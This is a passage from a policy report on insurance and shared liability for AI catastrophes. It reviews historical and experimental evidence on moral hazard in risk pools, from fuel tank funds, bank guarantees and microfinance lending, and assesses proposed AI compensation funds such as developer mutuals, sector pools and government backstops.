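The premiums help explain both changes. A privately insured station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Yin and colleagues estimate that putting off the work for a year was worth about $2,700 to the owner, mostly in interest. Replacing the tanks therefore made financial sense under private insurance, but waiting was cheaper under a state fund. Among the stations that stayed open, the number of tanks over 20 years old rose by 31% in Illinois and did not change in Michigan.

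### How far to trust the result

The main weakness is that only one state switched. Anything else that reduced leaks in Michigan after 1995 would make the insurance look more effective than it was. The study's small margins of error allow for mistakes in the records but not for such other causes. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve.

Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one would raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt that many owners hid leaks, though nobody has counted the unreported ones. The fine for failing to report a suspected leak was $11,000 a day, the insurer could cancel the owner's cover, and inspectors tested the ground whenever an owner removed a tank.

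The fund's closing date could also have distorted the figures, because owners had a reason to look for leaks and report them while the state would still pay. Leaving out 1995 removes much of any such rush, but leaks reported in 1994 that would otherwise have been reported later would make the old system look worse and the new one better. Faster tank replacement should have had the opposite effect, raising Michigan's count after 1995, since North Carolina DEQ notes that owners often discover leaks when they upgrade their tanks.

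The evidence on tank age is weaker than the leak counts, because the records lack installation dates for 14% of tanks in Michigan and 53% in Illinois. The switch probably reduced leaks substantially, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Nine more states had ended their funds by 2007, so other researchers could check whether leaks fell there too.

Michigan's experience supports risk-based contributions but provides no evidence about mutual monitoring, because nobody expected gas stations to inspect each other. Tank risks are also unusually easy to price, because an insurer can learn a lot from a tank's age and material. Insurers have no comparably simple facts for estimating how likely an AI model is to cause harm.

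The state funds did not reliably pay for cleanups either. By August 2004, claims exceeded the money available in 12 states' funds. North Carolina was ordering cleanup work at only 153 of its 2,680 high-risk sites, because a new law limited the work to what its fund could promptly pay for.

### Bank insurance before the crash

Fuel taxes paid for most of the tank funds, so one owner's leak cost the other owners little. Bank guarantee funds were closer to an AI pool, because the members paid for each other's failures.

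Eight American states passed laws creating deposit insurance funds between 1907 and 1917. Each member bank paid a small yearly contribution based mainly on its deposits, and could owe a capped extra payment if the fund ran short. Federally chartered banks, called national banks, could not join, so *Stealing Deposits* (Calomiris and Jaremski, 2016) compares insured banks with uninsured ones in the same places.

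They used records of about 11,000 banks from 1900 to 1920. They measured how much more the insured banks changed than national banks in the same state, then subtracted the corresponding difference between state-chartered and national banks in nearby states without insurance. This removes the effects of anything that helped every bank in a state, such as a local boom, and of anything that helped state-chartered banks across the region.

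Insurance increased a bank's deposits by about 31% and its loans by 25%. As a share of the bank's assets, it cut the cash available for withdrawals by 3.5 percentage points and the owners' capital, which absorbs losses on bad loans, by 2.6 points.

The timing suggests that the insurance caused the growth. Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but these took effect only after further legislation, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Deposits did not shift strongly to state banks until the insurance took effect. If local conditions had caused both the laws and the growth, the shift should have come earlier.

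Much of the extra risk came during the First World War, when crop prices nearly doubled and insured banks in farming counties lent heavily. Prices collapsed after 1920. All the funds stopped paying during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every system except Texas's. For years before prices collapsed, someone counting only bank failures could have missed the danger. An AI pool could look equally safe while its members took more risk.

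These funds paid only after a bank had failed, when its owners had already lost their capital. That resembles an exhaustion trigger, which in the economic model leaves a firm as careful as it would be without a pool. The banks took more risk anyway because the insurance had removed another restraint, the threat that depositors would leave. Uninsured depositors moved their money away from banks with little capital or many foreclosed properties, but insured depositors largely ignored these signs.

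Business customers can avoid a developer that might be unable to pay them for harm, but a stranger injured by an AI system never had that power over its developer. A pool that paid only outsiders would therefore remove little of this pressure on developers. If the pool also covered business customers, they would have less reason to avoid such a developer.

A smaller 2015 study by Aldunate provides some evidence against a large effect. It compared three pairs of states and found faster deposit growth but no increase in risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski think its sample was too limited because it covered only one year before the insurance began and one year after.

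The effects were also generally smaller in Kansas, where banks could choose whether to join. Even so, Wheelock and Wilson found in 1995 that insured banks there failed more often than uninsured ones. Insurance may have made members reckless, or reckless banks may have been more eager to join. A voluntary AI pool would face the same selection problem, because the developers most likely to cause harm would gain most from membership.

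### Banks that could close each other

Some earlier guarantee schemes had better results. *Is Deposit Insurance Necessary* (Calomiris, 1990) contrasts failed compulsory state systems with successful ones in which banks were liable for each other and regulated themselves. Before the Civil War, the successful systems were in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa. According to FDIC (2024), Indiana's banks guaranteed each other's debts directly, while Ohio and Iowa combined a mutual guarantee with a fund. New York, Vermont and Michigan had only funds.

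New York's fund charged every bank the same percentage of its capital. Three state commissioners, who could not own bank shares, supervised as many as 90 banks. They could close a bank only if it was insolvent or had broken the law. In 1841, four banks failed and their creditors claimed over $1.7 million from a fund that held $572,000. The state had to borrow nearly $1 million to help pay the fund's debts, and creditors of failed banks waited until as late as 1847 to be paid. People who held a failed bank's notes and needed money sooner often had to sell them for 30–50% below face value.

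In Indiana, each of 13 banks was liable for all the debts of the others and had a director on the board that supervised them all. The board examined every bank two or three times a year and could restrict its loans, limit its dividends or close it. The banks stopped exchanging their notes for coins during the panic of 1837, but none failed between 1834 and 1857.

Ohio's board had similar powers, yet four of its banks failed, and the other members redeemed the failed banks' notes in full. Weber (2011), in *Bank Liability Insurance Schemes Before 1865*, argues that members controlled moral hazard only where they had the power to restrain each other and a strong incentive to do so. Clement (2010), in *An Antebellum Lesson*, reports Weber's estimates that if one average bank failed, each of the others stood to lose about 20% of its capital in Indiana but only about 5% in Ohio. Ohio's figure was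 lower because roughly 33 banks shared the loss and they guaranteed only each other's notes.

A small AI pool would give each member a similarly large stake, but the members would also need powers like those of Indiana's board. A developer that knew a rival was about to release a dangerous model could do little if the pool could only collect money afterwards.

One successful system with 13 banks is limited evidence, since Indiana may have had better bankers. The economist Hartley disputes that the guarantees in Indiana, Ohio and Iowa succeeded at all. In *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, Goodspeed (2017) tested the question more systematically. He compared 972 banks in counties on either side of state borders between 1794 and 1863, reasoning that neighboring counties had similar economies.

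Goodspeed's results for Indiana's kind of guarantee, which covered all debts, are mixed. The guarantee made a bank 7.9 percentage points less likely to fail in the panic of 1837, but over the whole period, each extra year under it was associated with a 1.2-point higher chance of failure. Monitoring may have weakened with time. The increase could also come from Goodspeed's definition of failure, which includes any bank that stops lending, so Indiana's banks may count as failures simply because their system ended in 1857.

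His result for guarantees that covered only notes, as Ohio's did, is harder to explain away. Each extra year under such a guarantee raised a bank's chance of failing in the panic of 1857 by 2.2 percentage points, and Ohio's system continued until 1863.

Goodspeed found clearer benefits from double liability, a rule that made a failed bank's shareholders pay in more money, usually up to the face value of their shares. Each extra year under this rule lowered the chance of failure in the 1857 panic by about one percentage point. Banks under the rule also held more reserves and borrowed less relative to their capital. Making a bank's own shareholders pay more seems to have reduced failures more dependably than making other banks pay.

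### Shareholder-owned and mutual insurers

The state guaranty funds that inspired Friedman's exhaustion trigger had an effect similar to that of the later bank funds, but only on some insurers. When an insurer fails, the fund in most states charges the surviving insurers in proportion to their premiums and uses the money to pay the failed company's policyholders. Most states created their funds at different dates in the years after 1969.

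Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, examined the investments of property and liability insurers before and after guaranty funds began. Shareholder-owned insurers moved into riskier investments afterward, while mutual insurers did not. Neither result fits the idea that the threat of retrospective calls made insurers monitor each other, which should have made their investments safer.

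Ownership probably explains the difference. If a risky investment succeeds, an insurer's shareholders keep the profit, and if it bankrupts the company, the fund bears part of the loss. A mutual has no separate shareholders to gain at its policyholders' expense. A general change in financial markets is a less likely cause, since it should have affected both kinds of insurer. But mutuals may differ in other ways, such as how they pay their managers.

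The study compared the owners of the firms taking the risks, not of the fund, so it isn't an argument for organizing an AI pool as a mutual. The members of such a mutual would be companies such as OpenAI, whose investors would still profit from successful risks.

The study also casts doubt on whether retrospective calls encourage insurers to monitor each other. A typical state has hundreds of insurers, so each pays only a small part of a rival's losses. Many can also recover some of the cost through tax credits or higher premiums. Developers in a small AI pool would each bear much more of a rival's losses, especially if they could not pass the cost on.

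### Oil wells and the judgment-proof baseline

Whether a pool weakens safety also depends on how careful its members would be without it. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) tested this with oil and gas producers in Texas. When a well stops producing, its operator must plug it to keep oil and salt water out of the groundwater. A small operator could avoid this cost by going bankrupt, which left the state to plug the well.

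From 2002, Texas required well operators to post a bond. Many had previously been able to pay a small fee instead. An operator with up to ten wells needed a $25,000 bond, and one with 100 or more needed a $250,000 bond. If an operator doesn't plug its wells, the company that sold the bond pays the state and then tries to recover the money from the operator. The company therefore has a reason to charge risky operators more or refuse them.

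Among small firms, pollution and other environmental problems fell substantially, and so did production. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The rest came from wells whose environmental damage and other costs exceeded the value of their output.

This is good evidence that being judgment-proof makes firms take less care. At least for startups, it weakens Trout's suggestion that being judgment-proof is not the main problem in AI. However, the small operators Boomhower studied had less reason than AI companies do to put market share ahead of avoiding damages.

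The reform also had a cost, since some small operators left the industry, as small AI developers might under an asset requirement.

### Car insurance and road deaths

Requiring insurance does not always make people more careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, found that more car insurance led to more deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998. Many states made car insurance compulsory during that period, and Cohen and Dehejia used these laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states.

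Under no-fault laws, injured drivers claim from their own insurers and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. The same study found that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. A careless driver in a no-fault state pays for less of the harm to others, much as a vaccine manufacturer does under the federal fund.

The evidence on no-fault laws is divided. In a 2001 study for RAND, Loughran found no measurable effect on accidents. States that adopted these laws may also have differed from other states in ways that are hard to measure, such as how strictly police enforced speed limits.

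Compulsory cover may have worked better for oil wells than for drivers because an oil operator must repay the bond company for whatever the company pays out. A driver's insurer normally pays for harm to others and does not ask the driver to repay it. The insurer can raise the premium after an accident, but for most of the period Cohen and Dehejia studied, it could not observe how someone drove from day to day.

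An AI insurer could require access to a developer's test results and incident logs, which would give it more information than a car insurer usually had.

### The pattern across the funds

The table compares these arrangements. "Retention" here means what the responsible party still had to lose.

| Arrangement | Did contributions track risk? | Could members monitor each other? | Retention | Effect |
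|---|---|---|---|---|
| State fuel tank funds | No | No | Small or none | More leaks than under private insurance |
| Private tank insurance in Michigan | Yes | No, but insurers checked tanks | Usually at least $5,000 | Leaks fell over 20% more than in Illinois |
| New York bank fund, from 1829 | No | No | Bank's capital | Fund ran out of money |
| Indiana bank guarantee, 1834–57 | No | Yes, with strong incentives | Bank's capital | No failures by Weber's count |
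| Ohio bank guarantee, 1845–63 | No | Yes, with weaker incentives | Bank's capital | Four failures, all notes redeemed |
| State bank funds, from 1908 | No | Little | Bank's capital | More risk, then collapse |
| Insurer guaranty funds | No | Little | Insurer's capital | More risk at shareholder-owned insurers only |
| Texas oil and gas bonds | Partly | No, but bond sellers could | Operator's assets | Less pollution from small firms |
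| Compulsory car insurance | Partly | No | Usually none for harm to others | More deaths |

Risk generally rose when contributions were flat and members could not restrain each other. It fell for tank owners and small oil producers when an outside company priced the risk. Indiana's experience suggests that mutual monitoring can also limit risk under flat contributions if each member has a lot to lose, but the evidence for this comes mostly from that one system.

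Three cases do not fit the pattern neatly. Mutual insurers took no more risk under a flat-rate fund, Ohio's banks failed even though they could supervise each other, and road deaths rose even though car insurers charge bad drivers more. The last two suggest that a pool cannot rely on members to supervise each other when they have little reason to, or on premiums that don't reflect most of what makes someone dangerous.

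A large retention did not prevent moral hazard either. The owners of banks in the later state funds could lose all their capital, but they took more risk once depositors stopped watching the banks. An exhaustion trigger would therefore be safer if the pool also inspected its members, especially where its promise to pay made customers and lenders less careful about which developers they dealt with.

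## Experiments on joint liability and mutual monitoring

Indiana's banks are the main historical evidence that companies liable for each other's losses will keep each other careful, but the banks were not randomly assigned to that system. In a controlled experiment, researchers can randomly make some people liable for each other's losses and others liable only for their own, then compare how the two groups behave.

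Most of these experiments involve small lending groups in developing countries. Under joint liability, a few borrowers, often neighbors, must repay each other's loans, and none of them can borrow again if a loan goes unpaid. The experiments are relevant here because the theory that members of a pool will monitor each other was largely about these groups, although the borrowers have little in common with AI developers. If monitoring fails among neighbors, there is less reason to expect it to work among rival companies.

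### A pool without monitoring

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, created a small mutual pool in a German laboratory, with 112 students in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, a student had €1.50 and could lose €1 of it. Spending 50 cents on prevention removed the risk, and spending 25 cents halved it.

Each cent of prevention therefore saved two cents in expected losses. Students who bore their own losses did best on average by spending the full 50 cents. The pool's four members split all losses equally, so each cent saved the student who spent it only half a cent. A purely selfish student in the pool would have spent nothing.

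On average, students spent 88% of the maximum when they bore their own losses and 57% in the pool. Selfish students would have cut their spending much more. Students in the pool tended to spend more after causing a loss, as if they felt responsible for it.

However, spending in the pool trended down from about 70% of the maximum in the first round to 44% in the tenth, and the share of students who spent nothing rose from 10% to about 30%. Students could see the group's losses but not whether carelessness or bad luck had caused them, and they spent less when others had lost more. An AI pool could deteriorate in the same way after a good start, although the students had no retention, no risk-based contributions and no way to inspect each other. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer suggest adding a deductible and monitoring members more closely after each loss.

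### Seeing a partner's choice and refusing it

*Contract Structure, Risk Sharing, and Investment Choice* (Fischer, 2010) tested the effect of monitoring with 256 microfinance borrowers in Chennai, India. (Econometrica published the final version in 2013, with the same main conclusions.) The borrowers played in pairs for prizes of up to a week's income. In each round, a borrower took a loan of 40 rupees and chose one of eight projects. Riskier projects paid more on average, but the four riskiest could leave her unable to repay. A borrower who failed to repay had to sit out the rest of the game. Her partner had to sit out too under joint liability, but not under individual liability.

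Partners could always talk, but in some games a divider hid their choices from each other. With the divider, joint liability led the less cautious borrowers, about 30% of the total, to take much more risk. The average profit of the projects they chose, which Fischer uses as his measure of risk, was 26% higher than under individual liability. They did not give their partners more money for bearing the extra risk. The increase in risk-taking disappeared when partners could see each other's choices.

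Some borrowers could also veto a partner's project, which replaced it with the riskless one. With the divider in place, the veto cut the less cautious borrowers' measure of risk by 22%. Across all borrowers, risk fell to 6% below its level when each was entirely on her own. The veto made little difference when choices were already visible.

The veto also blocked projects that were worth the risk. A partner who would help pay for a failure, but had no claim on the profits, had good reason to refuse. A rival AI developer would have even more reason, since delaying a competitor's model could win it customers. When Fischer made partners split all their income equally, they chose more profitable projects and none defaulted. AI developers could hardly split their income this way without giving up competition. It would be safer to give the veto to an independent board that applied a published standard.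 Some excess caution might be worth accepting in AI, because a project that is profitable for its developer can still endanger outsiders.

Borrowers who can observe each other do not always take fewer risks. Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues (2011), in *Group Lending or Individual Lending?*, report that in *Microfinance Games*, an experiment in a Peruvian market, joint liability increased risk-taking when borrowers knew each other's strategies. Risk-taking fell sharply when borrowers chose their own partners, because similar people paired up. A pool of AI developers that chose its members might be safer for the same reason, but the developers it rejected would still operate, and the people they harmed would have no pool to compensate them.

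### Removing joint liability from real loans

Field trials with real loans have found that group liability has little effect on repayment. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports a trial with a Philippine bank that lent to women with small businesses. The bank removed group liability from 80 randomly chosen lending centers and kept it in 89 others. Members of all the centers still made payments at weekly meetings. Over 34 months, the change had no measurable effect on default.

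Members watched each other less once they were no longer liable for each other's debts. In a survey, newer members of the converted centers were noticeably less accurate about how often others had defaulted. Joint liability had therefore encouraged monitoring, as the theory predicts, but the monitoring did not improve repayment.

Repayment could hardly improve, since existing clients had repaid all but about 0.1% of what they owed within 30 days of the due date. The result is also less precise for how many borrowers were late than for how much money was late. About 3% of existing clients' loans were still overdue after 30 days, and the margin of error ranges from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of three.

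These borrowers had joined under group liability, which might already have kept out risky borrowers. The bank therefore ran a second trial in 124 new villages, randomly assigning each to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. After about two years, repayment was again similar under all three arrangements. But the bank opened centers in only 68 of the villages, partly because its loan officers were reluctant to lend without guarantors.

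Attanasio and colleagues ran a trial with 1,148 women in 40 Mongolian villages, randomly assigning each village to group loans, individual loans or no loans. After 18 months, repayment did not differ significantly between the two kinds of loan. But women with group loans were more likely to start a business and gave less money to family and friends. Joint liability may have made them more disciplined in how they used the money.

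Other pressures to repay probably explain much of the result. Philippine borrowers who missed a payment still had to face their neighbors at the next meeting, and in Mongolia the individual loans required collateral. In the Philippines, borrowers with weak ties to their group had more trouble repaying after group liability ended. AI developers also lack the ties that neighbors have, so formal liability might matter more to them than to the average borrower, though the evidence for this comes from one subgroup in one trial.

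Repayment is an imperfect measure of care, because a partner can repay a reckless borrower's loan. In Fischer's experiment, defaults fell from 2.8% under individual liability to 1.4% under joint liability, even though some borrowers took more risk when nobody could see their choices. A compensation fund for AI harms that paid every claim could hide carelessness in the same way.

The Philippine trials also suggest that good borrowers may dislike being liable for others' debts. Groups often clapped when the bank announced the end of group liability, and centers that switched to individual liability had about 18% more active accounts. They were also 37% less likely to close, according to the research center J-PAL, although that estimate is imprecise. Careful developers might likewise leave a voluntary AI pool to avoid being liable for others.

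### The cost of monitoring

*Moral hazard and peer monitoring in a laboratory microfinance experiment* (Cason, Gangadharan and Maitra, 2012) compared borrowers who could pay to monitor each other with borrowers whom the lender monitored. When peer monitoring cost less than the lender's monitoring, it led to more loans, more monitoring and better repayment.

Neighbors usually meet that condition, but rival AI developers may not, because they guard their models and training methods from each other. Inspectors employed by the pool might cost them less than mutual monitoring.

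A retention can reduce the need for monitoring. *A little skin in the game* (2018), by Flatnes and Carter, reports an experiment in Tanzania that combined joint liability with each borrower's own collateral, which serves much the same purpose as a retention.

### When one firm cannot pay

In the lending experiments, the borrowers and the lender bear the losses. Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, studied harm to outsiders instead. In Strasbourg, 240 participants played firms in pairs, and each pair jointly caused pollution. Over 20 rounds, each firm chose how much to spend, from 0 to 23, on reducing the harm. The best level for society was about 13 for each firm.

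Under separate liability, each firm owed only half the damages. Under joint and several liability, it also owed whatever its partner could not pay. The table shows average spending.

| Firms able to pay their share | Liability rule | Richer firm | Poorer firm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both | Joint and several | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| Both | Separate | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| Richer firm only | Joint and several | 15.9 | 3.1 |
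| Richer firm only | Separate | 15.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | Joint and several | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Neither | Separate | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Firms that could not pay spent very little, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. When neither firm could pay, spending was close to zero by the last round. But Garcia and colleagues note that Angelova and others found no effect of insolvency on care in a 2014 experiment.

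In theory, a solvent firm with an insolvent partner should have spent 19.6 under joint and several liability and 16.1 under separate liability, but in the experiment it spent almost the same under both. Making a rich developer cover a poor deployer's share might therefore do little to make the developer more careful.

Garcia and colleagues conclude that separate liability was better for society when at least one firm was insolvent, and that joint and several liability was better when both were solvent. But their measure counts only the total harm and the cost of reducing it, not whether victims receive compensation, so their conclusion is a weak argument against using joint and several liability to protect victims.

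### How far AI developers resemble borrowers

The experiments are most useful for deciding what powers an AI pool's members would need. Fischer's borrowers could talk throughout, but this did not stop the less cautious from exploiting their partners when choices were hidden. A pool that relied on meetings and voluntary reports might have the same problem, which supports giving it inspection rights and powers like those of Indiana's banking board.

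Even then, the information would be harder to interpret. A Chennai borrower had to understand one choice among eight projects with known odds, while an AI developer makes thousands of choices that affect safety, and its own staff may not know which ones matter. Losses were also frequent in the laboratory. A student in the German pool who spent the average amount on prevention had a 43% chance of a loss in each round, so feedback came quickly. Members of a catastrophe pool might go a decade without a claim and could become careless without noticing.

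A company that might owe $3 billion for a rival's accident has far more reason to pay for monitoring than a student in these experiments who might lose 25 cents, so the results could be too pessimistic about AI pools. But managers may ignore a remote risk, however large, when they are rushing to release a product.

Personal ties probably helped in the Philippines, but they cannot explain all the results. About three-quarters of Fischer's participants played with someone from a different lending center, and visibility still restrained them.

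The borrowers also had no trade secrets to protect and did not have to worry about antitrust law. Insurers' partial exemption from American antitrust law might not protect AI developers that agreed to delay a competitor's model, even if they were sincerely concerned about safety. A pool would probably need rules that kept members' commercial staff out of its safety decisions.

### Experiments with AI companies

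No published controlled experiment appears to have tested whether AI developers take more or less care when they share losses. The closest work is a simulation of companies that use AI. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model make decisions for 300 simulated firms over 300 simulated days. At the end, 84% of the firms were using AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it was not. The average number of bankruptcies was 1.3 with insurance and 4.3 without insurance.

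Yuan and colleagues held moral hazard constant, so their results are not evidence that insurance makes firms safer. The simulation does suggest that insurance could increase total accidents. If insurance leads about 13% more firms to use AI and the number of accidents per firm stays the same, the total will also rise by about 13%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra use is worth. The results come from only three pairs of simulation runs, and a language model's choices may differ from those of real managers.

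Economic models don't supply the missing evidence either. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) predicts that a model provider may spend too little on safety because its customers get much of the benefit, but its analysis excludes catastrophes and does not measure how real companies behave.

A real experiment would be easiest with deployers, since there are too few leading developers for a useful random comparison. An insurer with thousands of business customers could offer a random group of them a larger retention for a lower premium and inspect another random group more often. If it counted incidents as well as claims, it could learn within a few years which change made companies more careful.

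## Proposals for shared AI compensation funds

Anthropic has warned investors in the prospectus for its planned IPO that an AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Several proposals would fill this gap with other people's money. They differ mainly in who pays and when.

| Proposal | Pays when | Money comes from | Sits above |
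|---|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability | A developer cannot pay what it owes | Rival developers | The developer's assets and insurance |
| Developers' mutual | A member causes a catastrophe | The members | Ordinary insurance |
| Sector pools | AI harms someone in that sector | Developers and deployers in the sector | Nothing, because victims claim from the pool directly |
| Government backstop | An official certifies a catastrophe | The state | All industry money |
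| Catastrophe bonds | A defined event occurs | Investors, whom developers pay | Ordinary insurance |

### Rivals pay what a failed developer cannot

Friedman would require frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced AI, to cover any damages from a catastrophe that the liable developer can't pay. Any insurance that developer has would pay first, so buying more of it would raise the pool's attachment point, the level of loss at which the other developers start paying. Friedman is a law student who was a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI in 2025, and his plan has no obvious commercial sponsor.

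When a developer fails, its rivals share the unpaid amount in proportion to their risk scores. If the developer leaves $30 billion unpaid and its four rivals have scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1, they owe $12 billion, $9 billion, $6 billion and $3 billion. If the rival with a score of 2 lowered its score to 1, it would owe about $3.3 billion instead of $6 billion.

The company receives this reward for safety only if a rival has a catastrophe. If the chance of that is 1% a year, the lower score is worth about $27 million a year. The other three companies would pay the whole difference, so members would probably argue about each other's scores.

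Friedman's default is an exhaustion trigger, under which the pool pays only after the developer has exhausted its own resources. He considers this the cleanest way to limit moral hazard, but would consider dropping it where a company's failure could make the public less safe, for example because a foreign competitor might buy its assets. The pool could instead start paying above a fixed sum or a percentage of what the developer can pay, or when a public authority decides.

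It makes more sense to set the amount a developer pays before the pool takes over as a percentage of its money, because a fixed sum could be trivial for Alphabet and ruinous for a startup. In the economic model used earlier, a developer that stands to lose all of its $10 billion runs a 0.5% yearly risk of a $40 billion accident. If the pool took over once the developer had paid 80% of its money, the risk would rise only to 0.63%. If the owners also expected $20 billion in future profits and the pool let them keep the company, the increase would be much larger, from 0.17% to 0.63%.

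To limit this effect, Friedman suggests treating the payment as a loan and denying the developer government grants and some legal protections. A loan keeps the developer's future profits at stake. But rivals then get their money back only if the developer does well, which gives them a reason not to compete with it too hard.

### Would rivals watch each other?

Friedman argues that moral hazard could be useful, because companies that think the pool has made a rival more reckless have more reason to restrain that rival.

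As a rough test, the table shows the model's yearly risk of the $40 billion accident when four rivals share whatever the developer does not pay. It assumes that the rivals can see how much the developer spends on safety and can pay the developer to spend more.

| Arrangement | No rival acts | One rival acts | All four act together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pool | 0.5% | – | – |
| Pool with exhaustion trigger | 0.5% | 0.29% | 0.125% |
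| Pool pays everything above $2.5 billion | 2% | 0.42% | 0.125% |

The results partly support Friedman. When the pool pays everything above $2.5 billion, each rival has $9.4 billion at stake, and one of them acting alone would find it worthwhile to cut the risk from 2% to 0.42%. But the exhaustion trigger is safer whether one rival acts or none does. Without that trigger, safety depends heavily on the monitoring, and if it fails, the risk is four times what it would be with no pool.

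A shared compensation fund is likely to fail at least some of the time, because each rival would prefer that another one paid. Mengesha describes the same problem in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*: companies invest too little in preparing for AI emergencies because the benefits are spread widely while the costs fall on a few.

Friedman's best answer concerns safety tools that any developer can copy. A company now has little reason to develop such a tool for its rivals, but if it shared their losses, it would gain from giving the tool away. This seems more realistic than expecting companies to pay for a rival's safety staff, although one company would still have to pay to develop the tool.

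Secrecy is a harder problem, because the table assumes that rivals can see what the developer spends. To protect trade secrets, the pool could use its own inspectors instead, but members would then have to act on warnings they could not check themselves.

Antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to limit competition, is another obstacle. Friedman expects American courts to accept genuine safety agreements after weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. While shared audits would probably be easy to defend, an agreement to keep a rival's model off the market would be much harder, even though it might matter most before a catastrophe.

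### A mutual for the largest developers

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that frontier developers own a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper argues that courts are slow and that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation into what went wrong.

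The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues places an industry mutual in the middle of a waterfall, with private insurers below it and the government above. According to CSIS, the sketch has a bottom layer of roughly $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Trout and colleagues describe the proportions as illustrative and leave the details, including how to set contributions, to later work.

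If five developers each paid in $100 million a year, they would need 40 years to save $20 billion. The mutual would therefore have to rely mostly on borrowing or on retrospective calls, made after a loss, of up to $4 billion per member.

Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms insure each other, although they compete for clients and could buy cover elsewhere. He suggests that AI companies do the same to protect themselves against the shared liability he proposes. Members that meet a minimum standard would get basic cover, and those that take further precautions would get more. This would give members a direct reason to improve, provided the mutual was willing to leave a large developer with only basic cover.

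Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. The company already requires its customers to meet its own safety standard, with outside tests every quarter, so it could gain business if a mutual adopted a similar system. Trout has said he completed the research for an earlier essay on AI insurance before he joined the company, without its funding. The July report lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, with a note that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

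Trout and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a mutual would be independent enough of any single member to restrain it, but it would not be independent of all its members together. If all five developers wanted weaker standards or lower contributions, their own insurer could hardly refuse. Trout and colleagues recommend working with reinsurers, which could provide an outside check if they put enough of their own money at risk in the mutual.

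### How shipowners' clubs pay large claims

Shipowners began insuring each other through clubs in 1855, after a British law exposed them to large new liabilities that ordinary insurers did not want to cover. Twelve clubs now cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and the largest claim in their history is testing how they share losses.

In March 2024, the container ship Dali hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Rosanes reports in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* that the clubs now expect to pay more than $2.8 billion. The table divides $2.8 billion among the layers as they stood before the clubs raised their limits in 2026. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

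| Layer | Limit | Share of the Dali claim |
|---|---:|---:|
| The ship's own club | 10 | 10 |
| All the clubs together | 90 | 90 |
| Reinsurance | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Overspill reinsurance | 1,000 | 700 |
| Calls on shipowners | Varies | 0 |

The clubs' shared layer therefore pays about 3% of the claim, and nearly all the rest comes from outside reinsurers. For the biggest losses, the clubs mainly buy reinsurance as a group, which lets them get far more cover than any club could alone. AI developers cannot yet copy this, because few insurers will sell them catastrophe cover. An AI pool would have to bear the large layers itself or leave them to the state.

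The claim also shows why a pool needs its own cash. A reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of the overspill layer, which the clubs had never used. The clubs advanced the money from their $6.8 billion in reserves until the reinsurer agreed to pay. Without those reserves, they might have had to bill shipowners.

A shipowner's payment for the reinsurance depends on the ship's type and size. According to UK P&I Club (2025), the 2026 rate is $1.02 per ton for container ships and $0.58 for dry cargo ships, so the owner of a 100,000-ton ship pays about $102,000 if it is a container ship and $58,000 if it carries dry cargo. The clubs raised the container rate by 15% and cut the dry cargo rate by 5% after looking at recent losses. Careful and careless owners of container ships pay the same reinsurance rate, although a club can charge a careless owner more for the club's own cover or refuse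 to insure the ship.

### Sector pools for AI

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes similar pools for AI in finance, healthcare and employment. Developers and deployers above a certain size would have to join. For example, an employer would have to join if it used AI for more than 10,000 employment decisions a year, and a developer if its systems handled more than 100,000 credit applications. Contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall for members that took precautions, such as regular checks for bias.

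Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault. The pool would then recover the money from any member that had been negligent or had broken the pool's rules. This is a good way to combine quick payment with individual responsibility, but the pool could recover only as much as that member could pay.

Each sector's pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim. All the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would pay the rest. For a $700 million loss in finance, the finance pool would pay $50 million, all the pools together $450 million, and reinsurers $200 million.

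The shared layer undermines Afroze's reason for separating the sectors, which is that their risks require different expertise. Hospitals would help pay for trading losses they could not have prevented. Because companies in all three sectors may use the same few models, one defect could also lead to claims on every pool at once.

Afroze says that shipowners' clubs avoid moral hazard because all members pay for one member's large loss. Sharing the loss gives the other members a reason to monitor a careless shipowner, but it does not give the shipowner a reason to be careful. She offers no accident data to show that this monitoring works.

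### Government backstops

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layer of government coverage for AI catastrophes and introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents to determine how much coverage is needed. As in the American nuclear scheme, each company would pay first and the industry second, and the government would pay only for losses that exceeded those two layers.

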